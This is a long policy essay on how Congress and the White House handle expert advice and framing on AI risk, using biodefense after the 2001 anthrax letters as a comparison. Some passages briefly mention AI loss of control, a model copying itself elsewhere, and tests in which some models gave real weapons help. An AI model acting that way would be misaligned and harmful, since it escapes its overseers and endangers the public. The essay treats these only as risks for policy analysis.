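Some of the advisers who met President Clinton in 1998 stood to gain if the government bought more vaccines or research, but much of the expertise in biodefense was in government institutions such as Fort Detrick and the CDC. In AI, many of the best-informed people work for the companies that Congress would regulate. Officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do have to ask its developer or test it under an agreement that the developer can refuse.

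Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many experts on AI chips and a lot of revenue that depends on export rules. These experts may give accurate advice that leaves out whatever would hurt sales, and an official without technical training can't easily tell what is missing.

Hiring such people into government is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that anyone able to test frontier models can easily earn more in industry. When the government did appoint someone with experience at a leading company, the White House removed him because of that experience. A rule against appointing former company employees would avoid one kind of bias but exclude many of the people who have worked on frontier models.

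The companies also reach officials through lobbying. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, says that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is about 360 lobbyists, or about ten for each of the 35 former TechCongress fellows who work as congressional staff.

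Election spending is newer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. But the industry is divided over regulation. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one network of super PACs linked to OpenAI, which wants only federal regulation, and a rival network linked to Anthropic, which favours stricter rules and supports some state laws.

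The effect of this money is unclear. In a Montana primary, a super PAC backed by an OpenAI co-founder spent $877,000 on ads for one Republican, and the loser blamed the ads. But he lost by 30 points, so he might well have lost without them. In the study of 98 lobbying fights, campaign contributions did not predict which side won. But that study looked at officials already in office, while super PACs try to change who holds office.

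### Nine forums behind closed doors

In 2023 the Senate tried to hear from all these groups at once. Schumer, two Republicans (Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana) and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, formed a working group because AI cut across the responsibilities of so many committees. After three briefings that summer, one of them classified, they held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The opening session covered AI generally, and the others covered:

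- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses, such as housing and finance
- elections and democracy
- privacy and liability
- transparency and copyright
- safeguards against AI risks
- national security

More than 150 experts took part in the forums, typically 20 or more at each. They included technology executives, academics, investors, union officials and civil rights leaders. Senators moderated and wanted the guests to challenge one another, which witnesses at a hearing rarely do. The senators closed the forums to the public and the press.

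The results appeared in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. Its largest specific proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year, a figure the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had suggested earlier. The senators also wanted money for the AI Safety Institute. They were more tentative on regulation, encouraging committees to "consider" bills on matters such as deepfakes and a ban on social scoring, and to impose requirements on high-risk uses case by case where necessary. No general AI law followed, and the institute's budget stayed at $10 million.

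Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and data privacy all failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the closed-door hearings. They argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check their claims, and that without public hearings neither the press nor voters understood why Congress needed to act. Hickok and Rotenberg run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and had written to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for public hearings. Schumer said the bills failed because Senate Republicans had walked away from negotiations.

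Hickok and Rotenberg objected before the forums began, so they aren't judging only in hindsight. But their account of the cause is doubtful. Committees held ordinary public hearings on AI throughout, and the proposals that came out of them also stalled. For example, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for licensing AI companies in 2023, and it did not become law. The forums were not completely secret either, since the roadmap lists the attendees and links to their written statements. The lobbying study also found that failure is the usual result in Washington.

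The comparison with 1998 suggests another explanation. Clinton's seven experts mostly agreed, and within weeks they had sent a list of proposals with costs to a president who already wanted to act. The senators invited people who disagreed, then published the points on which they saw agreement. Almost everyone at such a meeting can accept more research money, but someone will usually oppose a binding rule. The senators' approach was probably fairer than Clinton's roundtable but less likely to produce a law.

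The forums are evidence against the premise that policymakers will prioritise what experts know once those experts have access to them. Over 150 people had access to the Senate leadership, but two years later the government's testing centre had no more money than before.

### Facts and stories: an experiment

Observational cases like these can't separate the effect of expert advice from other influences. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment instead, published as *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or, as the control, only background on the think tank, and its theme was either technological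 competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to conclude that stories work better. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI legislation. In *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) point out that this makes advocates' work harder, because the legislatures that most need information may be the least able to take it in.

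The experiment was large, randomised and preregistered, which makes it good evidence about engagement, but it is weak evidence about anything beyond that. The percentages are relative, so if 3 in 100 offices had clicked on the control message, a 34% increase would bring the number to about 4. A click takes a second and may come from an aide. No one measured whether a legislator changed position, introduced a bill or voted differently. The study also took place before ChatGPT's release, with state legislators, many of whom are part-time, and a senator's office in 2026 gets far more email about AI.

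In another experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) gave research on pending bills to randomly chosen members of a state legislature and tracked their support for those bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* includes an interview with Zelizer and presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. It also discusses a study which found that when legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If Congress works the same way on AI, an expert who persuades a few trusted committee members may influence many votes without meeting anyone else.

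### Knowledge or political will

Some AI safety advocates think officials now know enough to act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a summer 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, argues that good practices already exist and companies don't follow them. It cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses developers, in which the best company scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Officials don't force companies to do better, it says, because most officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

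By the essay's count, 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Only about three were pushing for safety at some political disadvantage to themselves. According to the essay, the number discussing these subjects has doubled every five and a half months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". That rate can't have held for the whole period, because even a single member would have become 40 in under two and a half years, and the real increase took over three. The count is probably out of date, since the essay predates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the AI bills of September 2026.

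Blaming inaction on a lack of "political will" can be circular, because one can infer that lack from every failure to act, much as Kingdon's followers can infer a shut window. A fairer test is to look at measures that specialists already know how to carry out. Companies that make synthetic DNA could check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Biosecurity experts have recommended this for years and the Trump administration included it in its AI Action Plan, but it still wasn't compulsory at the time of the essay. Similarly, Kratsios, Obernolte and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, all said in 2026 that the testing centre needed more resources, but its budget was the same as in 2024. The claim holds up well in both cases.

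The argument is weaker on the hardest problems. The essay concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, and experts still dispute whether licensing would restrain the leading companies or protect them. Staff who come to Hammond's office with no instructions beyond "do something on AI" work for someone who has some will to act but no plan. State legislators have shown plenty of will, introducing 1,346 AI bills in 48 states by June 2026, but nobody has settled which rules work.

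Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst to whom the essay responds at length, also doubts the remedy. He thinks many officials have heard about superintelligence and decided not to believe it, and that early laws could lock in a mistaken approach. The essay's own evidence on persuasion is discouraging. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, the most effective technique known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that advocates should repeat themselves more, but a funder could just as reasonably conclude that money spent on advocacy produces results slowly. The essay's estimates of what officials believe come mostly from meetings in Europe and at international bodies, and it notes that they draw on less knowledge of the United States.

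In Congress the two shortages are hard to separate, because members decide how much expertise to pay for. Zach Graves, one of Hammond's colleagues, thinks an OTA equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year, a trivial part of the federal budget. Kosar says Congress could create one whenever it liked but doesn't seem to want to. Voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, and few members are willing to argue otherwise.

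## How the description of a risk decides who acts on it

A member of Congress who wants to act on AI first has to decide what kind of problem it is. If AI mainly threatens jobs, the labour committees will want the bill. If AI systems discriminate, the judiciary committees have a better claim. If AI could help someone build a weapon, the subject belongs to people who work on defence and homeland security. A frame is a description that implies what kind of problem something is, and so who should deal with it.

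Frames emphasise some features of a complicated subject and leave out others. Schiff (2024) explains in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that this can change who seems to have a stake in the subject, whose expertise seems relevant, and even who has formal authority over it. Framing can also affect funding. Lederberg's circle described bioterrorism as a medical problem as well as a military one, which is partly why President Clinton's 1999 counterterrorism request included money for the health department.

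Some AI risks fit several descriptions. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of an AI system that can design DNA. The government could treat it as a munition under export control, as a software product or as a public health issue. Export-control officials would handle a munition and health officials would handle a public health issue, but no agency has general responsibility for software.

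### Opportunity first, ethics second

The federal government first described AI mainly as an economic opportunity. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategy documents that the government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on AI.gov. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs, from about 2,300 pages, by the problems, solutions, events, statistics and frames they contained.

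Innovation came up in 59 of the documents and ethics in 57, but innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 and ethics in only 12. Geopolitical rivalry appeared in 37 and was the most frequent frame in four. Officials also tended to treat ethics as a means to economic ends. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department worried that people might be slower to adopt an AI system if they suspected it of bias.

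Schiff also counted references to events and statistics, which are part of Kingdon's problem stream. The documents contained 274 references to events, about 96% of which concerned subjects such as military rivalry, technical advances or computers beating people at games. Only ten documents mentioned any protest, scandal or disaster. Very few mentioned cases such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, sexist hiring software or self-driving car crashes, though all of these had been in the news. Of the 294 references to statistics, 84% were about subjects such as the economy, education or technical performance rather than harm or unfairness. Even these counts are generous, because Schiff did not require a focusing event to be sudden or harmful.

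Ethical commitments also narrowed as they passed from government-wide statements to individual agencies. The road safety agency could work on the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars, and the armed forces on civilian casualties and on whether operators could trust autonomous weapons, but neither had any reason to take on inequality. Schiff suggests that ethical problems fared best where a technical fix seemed possible, as with privacy, and worst where they required social reform that no agency had the tools to carry out. By 2020 AI ethics was on the federal agenda, but many of the problems it covered had no agency to prioritize them.

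One person did all the coding, so nobody knows how closely a second reader would have agreed. Officials chose which documents to put on the website, and nearly all of the documents came from the executive branch, so they can't show what members of Congress were thinking.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Schiff's 2024 study of Congress uses 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify posts and articles about innovation, ethics or international competition, then tested whether a rise in one group's weekly output went with a rise in another's. The table shows the public's apparent influence on Congress. A standard deviation is a typical week-to-week swing in the number of public posts.

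| Subject of posts | Congress's average posts per week | Increase when public posts rose by one standard deviation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 6.66 | 22% | yes |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20% | yes |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13% | no |
| Competition | 0.81 | 4% | no |

The reverse effect of Congress on the public was only 1–3%. A second set of models covered all three groups together and looked for effects in later weeks. In these models, public posts accounted for 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress posted about AI.

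Schiff plausibly concludes that the public leads Congress on AI, but warns that the results don't prove causation. A big news story could have prompted both groups to post. The evidence for a contrast between economics and ethics is weaker. The two effects are about half an extra post a week and a quarter of one, and an effect that misses statistical significance isn't necessarily smaller than one that reaches it. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more interested in technology than most voters, and posting takes a member of Congress almost no effort.

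The trends over the three years may be more informative. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Members of Congress must have got much of their interest in ethics from somewhere other than these users. Researchers and advocacy groups are obvious candidates, but the study did not measure their influence. Competition with other countries also rose from almost none of Congress's posts to about a quarter, years before it became the main way the federal government framed AI.

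### From catastrophe to a race with China

After ChatGPT's release, witnesses and politicians began to talk about catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected examples in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a Senate committee in 2023 that loss of control over AI systems could come within a few years. Representative Don Beyer said Congress shouldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were.

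President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated AI as a possible source of weapons, alongside the older concern for people's rights. Describing AI this way gave three parts of the government specific jobs. A letter from four senators, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), summarises the parts of the order on catastrophic risk. NIST had to write guidance on testing AI models for biological and cyber dangers, and the Energy Department had to develop tools to assess whether a model's answers could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total.

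These jobs depended on who was president. In November 2024, ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations as the US government pivots* predicted a shift from safeguards to cutting red tape, because Donald Trump had promised to rescind the order. He did so in January 2025, among his first acts in office. In his own order, Trump described Biden's framework as containing "barriers to American AI innovation", according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. The reporting requirement had lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress had not passed the permanent framework the four senators had asked for.

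In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Companies had already used this language when advising the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions from Google, which said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition", and Amazon, which argued that open markets best served national security. The paper objects that once officials equate AI leadership with national security, they treat ordinary policy choices as questions of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible.

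The China frame was already common before 2025, while the Biden order was in force. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that company witnesses and senators often appealed to what it calls "AI nationalism". One chief executive warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation and described a distinctly American approach based on innovation.

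Politicians have since used competition with China to argue for many different policies, including less regulation at home and more control over what companies sell abroad. An interviewee in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) accepted that the competition is real but said that people use it to "unlock" other policies, including faster building of infrastructure, export controls and a ban on state AI laws. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson cited it when he rejected a moratorium on AI development, which he said would make the country "lose our edge to China" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

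The China frame has worked better on the White House than on legislators who have state laws to defend. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the one senator who voted to keep the ban, complained that China doesn't regulate AI province by province. But 17 Republican governors had opposed it, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called it a violation of states' rights. That December, House Republicans tried and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, as Semafor's *Debatable* describes. The president then acted without Congress, ordering his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

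### How AI became a partisan issue

AI was once one of the few subjects on which the parties cooperated. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* later compared members' views, and its headline described the results as "strikingly partisan".

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Republicans were consistently less willing than Democrats to support regulation, including policies on safety, fairness and unemployment, but the two groups differed less in their views of AI's effects. Experts might therefore convince both parties that a harm is real and still get only one of them to support a law.

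The kind of policy also affects who supports it. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and discusses the results in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Democrats were keener on bills to protect consumers, such as a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names. Support for bills to attract investment showed no clear party pattern. Parinandi warns that the data are already dated because they end around the time ChatGPT appeared.

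*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) proposes four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which groups take part, and which established policy field the issue ends up in. The last is closely related to framing. For instance, if legislators treat a bill on biased hiring software as a civil rights bill, the parties may divide over it as they already do over civil rights. The evidence comes from a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. All four cases concern regulation that passed, so they provide less evidence about how partisanship stops bills from passing. Congress may also work differently from state legislatures.

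National security was one field where the parties still expected to agree. After the 2024 election, Gary Peters, a Democratic senator, told ABC News that it was an area where he could work with Republicans on AI. People who worried about extreme risks therefore had a political as well as a technical reason to talk about weapons.

### What AI safety borrowed from biosecurity

In April 2024, Republican Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework for the most extreme AI risks. They sent it to the four senators who had run the AI Insight Forums. In their letter, they acknowledged bias, fraud and job losses but left those problems to other proposals. They concentrated on the risk that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

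The framework would have covered models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and were either general-purpose or built for work in one of those four fields. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would notify the government before training a model, protect it from theft and build in safeguards. They would also need a licence to release it, and the reviewers would consider only whether its safeguards against the four dangers were sufficient. They might license a low-risk model for open release, but a riskier one only for vetted customers.

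Loss of control was not among the four dangers. Officials had several reasons to find AI-enabled biological weapons easier to accept:

- **They already knew the threat.** The Office of Senator Jack Reed letter could cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. Nobody had to persuade these bodies that biological weapons exist, whereas loss of control had no comparable history.
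- **Agencies already handled it.** The senators suggested putting oversight in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of several agencies. Any of these could borrow biosecurity and nuclear specialists from elsewhere in the government. The government also had relevant tools, such as export controls and the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.
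- **It had a human enemy.** Terrorists and hostile states fit the way security officials normally think. In a loss-of-control accident the source of the danger might be a well-meaning American company.

Misuse was also easier to test for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, explained why in its comments on the framework (MIRI (2024)). Experts can test for misuse by listing the most dangerous actions and checking whether a person with the model's help can carry them out. Testing whether a model might act dangerously on its own requires evaluators to discover everything it can do, and nobody has a reliable method for that. AI safety specialists often chose biology for their examples too. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea of agreeing on safeguards before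 a model reaches a dangerous capability, and its detailed example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

Officials adopted the biological framing of AI risk while the evidence for it was still weak. In early 2024, a RAND experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with the help of language models and those made with the internet alone. OpenAI found at most a "mild uplift" from GPT-4, also not statistically significant. Biden's order came before either result, so officials were probably persuaded more by the familiarity of the danger than by any measurement of it.

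The evidence has since become stronger. Anthropic added protections to a new model in May 2025 because the model's knowledge of such weapons was improving. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people.

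Bergen compares these findings with a long record of exaggerated warnings. For two decades after 2001, terrorists managed only crude chemical weapons, and the Islamic State could not build an effective programme even though it had territory it could tax. He takes the present warnings more seriously partly because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That isn't a very good reason, since scientists also led the warnings of the 1990s, and company leaders may benefit when people think their products are powerful. The tests are better evidence, though a terrorist who got a helpful answer would still have to do difficult laboratory work.

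### One danger, or a way in

MIRI welcomed the senators' framework as a first step but wanted it to cover loss of control, because a model might cause a catastrophe even when everyone using it means well. MIRI also wanted tests from the training stage onwards, because a model might do harm during training or its developer's internal use, before an inspection just ahead of release.

The focus on weapons can be too narrow even within biology. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. If AI enables more people to attempt advanced experiments, more of them will work in poorly equipped laboratories or outside the usual safety rules. GovAI wants two measures that an official who thinks only about terrorists would have little reason to ask for: a register of accidents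 and near misses, and proof of safety training before people can use the riskiest AI tools.

Existing agencies can also hinder action on a risk as well as help it. When defence, health and homeland security officials are each responsible for part of a problem, each can leave the rest to the others. The Federation of American Scientists organised a meeting on AI and biology in Washington in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which also helped to fund it. Several of the more than 50 specialists there, who came from government, industry and universities, blamed slow progress on fragmented responsibility and a lack of champions for the subject.

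Supporters of the narrow frame reply that it gives Congress something it can pass. In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned their framework into a safety bill called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a title that borrows the language of the race with China. The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

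A narrow law might also have wider uses. MIRI noted that security measures against theft would, at least at first, help prevent a model from copying itself elsewhere. Licensing and advance notice could later apply to other dangers, and the framework would have required the oversight body to tell Congress about new risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security briefing for Congress, takes an even narrower approach. It describes the present risks as low and recommends only measures against the worst cases, such as testing standards and controlled access to the most sensitive biological data.

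The record so far partly supports the reply. Concern about biological risks survived the change of president better than most of Biden's AI policy, as the Action Plan's support for DNA screening shows. But DNA screening is among the measures that stalled, the senators' bill never became law, and Romney left the Senate in January 2025. Describing AI risk as a weapons problem won acceptance from both parties, but hardly any of the legislation and funding that would make it a priority.

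## Crises as openings, and how long the attention lasts

A proposal such as DNA screening can wait for years even with support from both parties. Advocates often assume that a disaster would end the wait, and sometimes one does. In *After Disaster*, Birkland tried to explain when disasters have this effect by comparing the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

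Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, defines "focusing event" more strictly than Kingdon did. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or show that harm is possible, and the harm must fall mainly on one area or group of people. Officials must also learn of it at almost the same time as the public. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

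The condition about timing matters because officials and companies usually hear of trouble first and can play it down, whereas a sudden disaster gives them no head start. But someone still has to use the opportunity. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland reports that most of the disasters changed which issues dominated their field, but that the politics afterwards varied with the type of event and how people in the field were organised. Seismologists and engineers formed a standing community that could use each earthquake to argue for research and better building standards. Hurricanes had few such advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock over legislation, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year later. Nuclear power had organised supporters as well as opponents, so an accident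 was more likely to start an argument than to produce a law.

School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research on floods finding that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that change comes as experience of a problem accumulates.

Attention can also fade before anyone acts. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public alarm subsides as people realise what a solution would cost. Birkland is less pessimistic because he thinks an event can lead to lasting institutions. The 2001 anthrax letters are a useful test because budget figures exist for more than a decade afterwards.

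### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, according to the Justice Department. The attacks fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, and the sender had chosen two groups with unusual influence over the political agenda.

The anthrax letters came within weeks of the 11 September attacks, so budget figures cannot show what effect the letters would have had alone. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), attributes the increase in research money to both the attacks and the anthrax letters in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

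The specialists who campaigned on bioterrorism in the 1990s had left the government with several programmes it could enlarge, including a system for detecting germs in city air. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *How BASIS grew into the BioWatch system* recounts that two national laboratories began work on it in spring 2000, because the Energy Department wanted it for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. It was ready by March 2001. At 1 a.m. on 6 October, 14 Livermore employees got calls telling them to report to work within three hours, and two days later their equipment was running in Washington.

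President Bush announced a national version, BioWatch, in January 2003. By the end of that year it was operating in more than 30 metropolitan areas, according to the National Academies. Results came 10 to 34 hours after a sample was collected. BioWatch was built to detect a cloud of germs released over a city, the kind of attack that specialists had been describing since the 1990s. It would probably have missed spores in an envelope, like those used in the attack that had just happened.

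The health department already had the medicine stockpile and the local health programme from the 1999 budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* reports that the department's spending against biological weapons rose ninefold, from $324 million in fiscal 2001 to $2.98 billion in 2002. The 1999 increase was larger in percentage terms but added only about $157 million.

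Research money arrived with less of a plan. By NIAID's account, the administration had already decided to spend a large sum on biodefense research, whether through NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. NIH got about $1.5 billion in new money for 2003, which the White House (2004) called the largest increase for any single initiative in the agency's history. NIAID had begun convening expert panels in February 2002 to work out what to study. This sequence, with the money decided on before its use, resembles Kingdon's garbage can more than a finished proposal waiting for its window.

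Companies have little reason to develop an anthrax or smallpox vaccine when the government is the only likely customer, so the government set money aside through Project BioShield to buy such products. Congress appropriated $5.6 billion for use over ten years, so supporters didn't have to win the funding again every year. The money didn't guarantee products, though, and the government had to cancel one major contract.

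The government also spent about $1.9 billion on at least 20 new or improved high-containment facilities, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Seven were new laboratories at biosafety level 4, the strictest level, which scientists use for viruses such as Ebola. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, by contrast, received roughly $1 million a year. Efforts to stop anyone from developing or acquiring biological weapons received less than 2% of all the money.

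Programmes sometimes failed even when they had a plan and money. *Biocrisis*, a history of American policy on biological threats, says that a programme to vaccinate emergency workers against smallpox failed because of poor communication and public worry about side effects.

Still, the overall commitment lasted much longer than Downs's cycle would suggest. Spending levelled off in 2004 and stayed roughly there for years. Sell and Watson, in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put civilian biodefense spending, excluding BioShield, at $5.8 billion in 2006 and an estimated $5.9 billion in 2013. Inflation reduced the value of that money by more than a tenth, and some programmes shrank. The 2014 request for state and local preparedness, for example, was 30% below the 2002 level. But the total survived the change of president and party in 2009, even though no second attack had renewed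 the alarm.

### Twentyfold, seventeenfold or fivefold

*Biocrisis* reports, citing a government document, that federal funding against bioterrorism grew twentyfold between 1999 and 2004. Other counts give very different multiples. In 2004 the Bush administration said spending had reached 17 times its 2001 level (CIDRAP News, *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*, 2004).

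| Source | What it counts | Starting year | Fiscal 2004 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Biocrisis* | federal bioterrorism funding | 1999, no amount given | no amount given | 20 times |
| Administration, in CIDRAP News | biodefense and public health preparedness | 2001, about $0.3 billion (implied) | $5.2 billion | 17 times |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | prevention and defence, including the military | 2001, $1.3 billion | $7.2 billion | about 5 times |
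| NIAID | its own biodefense research | 2001, $42 million | $1.6 billion | about 38 times |

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The Center's 2001 figure includes $734 million for the Pentagon, which had been defending troops against biological weapons long before the letters, so the same new money is a smaller multiple. The twentyfold figure is about right for the health department alone, whose funding rose from $173 million in 1999 (Wright's figure) to $3.7 billion in 2004 (the Center's). Part of that growth came before the letters, since the department's funding had nearly doubled by 2001.

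Even for a single year, analysts have to decide what counts as biodefense spending. Sell and Watson counted $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in the president's budget for fiscal 2014. Only $835 million of it, or 12%, was for programmes aimed solely at dealing with deliberate attacks on civilians, such as BioWatch. The other $5.86 billion was for programmes with wider purposes, such as helping hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients. People who think the country spends too little on biodefense can cite the $835 million, while those who think it spends too much can cite the total.

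Sell and Watson left out money meant only for pandemic flu and general disaster programmes that didn't mention biodefense, though both would help in an attack. Their $6.69 billion figure was a request that Congress had not yet approved, and most of the proposed increase over 2013 was for building a laboratory to study animal diseases. BioShield also distorts the annual totals, because the tables show its money in the year it became available, although agencies spent it over several years. This made civilian biodefense funding appear to jump by half in 2009.

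Departments also rename programmes, merge them or transfer them to other departments. The Center sometimes found inconsistencies between official documents on the same programme. Bookkeeping could therefore explain a change of a few per cent in federal biodefense spending, but not a ninefold rise in a year.

### A suspect from the Army's own laboratory

The Justice Department closed the anthrax case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, the Army biodefense scientist who had died in 2008, had acted alone. The scientific evidence was less conclusive, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The review committee agreed that the spores were genetically similar to those in a flask at Ivins's institute, but found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently.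 The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's case and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

The FBI's conclusion raised a problem for the response to the letters, because each new high-containment laboratory gives more people access to dangerous organisms, although better security can offset some of that risk. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reports that critics thought the spending had done more harm than good. The finding about Ivins made no visible difference to the budget. Civilian spending, excluding BioShield, was $5.5 billion in 2008, the year the FBI named him, and $5.7 billion in 2010. By then laboratories, state health departments and companies had depended on the money for years, and few would have wanted to revisit its purpose.

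Some scientists had objected earlier, on different grounds. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director, signed by 758 microbiologists according to Miller's *Scientists*. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor who helped organise the letter, argued that biodefense was leaving critical basic research undone. According to *Biocrisis*, the signatories calculated that grants for work on potential weapons had risen by 1,500% while other microbiology grants had fallen by 47%. They thought these priorities were the wrong way round, because natural diseases killed far more people than attacks did.

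NIAID replied that NIH would never have received the biodefense money otherwise. Its budget for everything else had grown by more than half since 2000. It also found mistakes in the signatories' analysis. They had counted grants from four review panels, when NIAID's bacterial research went through as many as 30. They had also compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter. Some of the biodefense money also went to diseases they had accused NIH of neglecting, including tuberculosis and salmonella.

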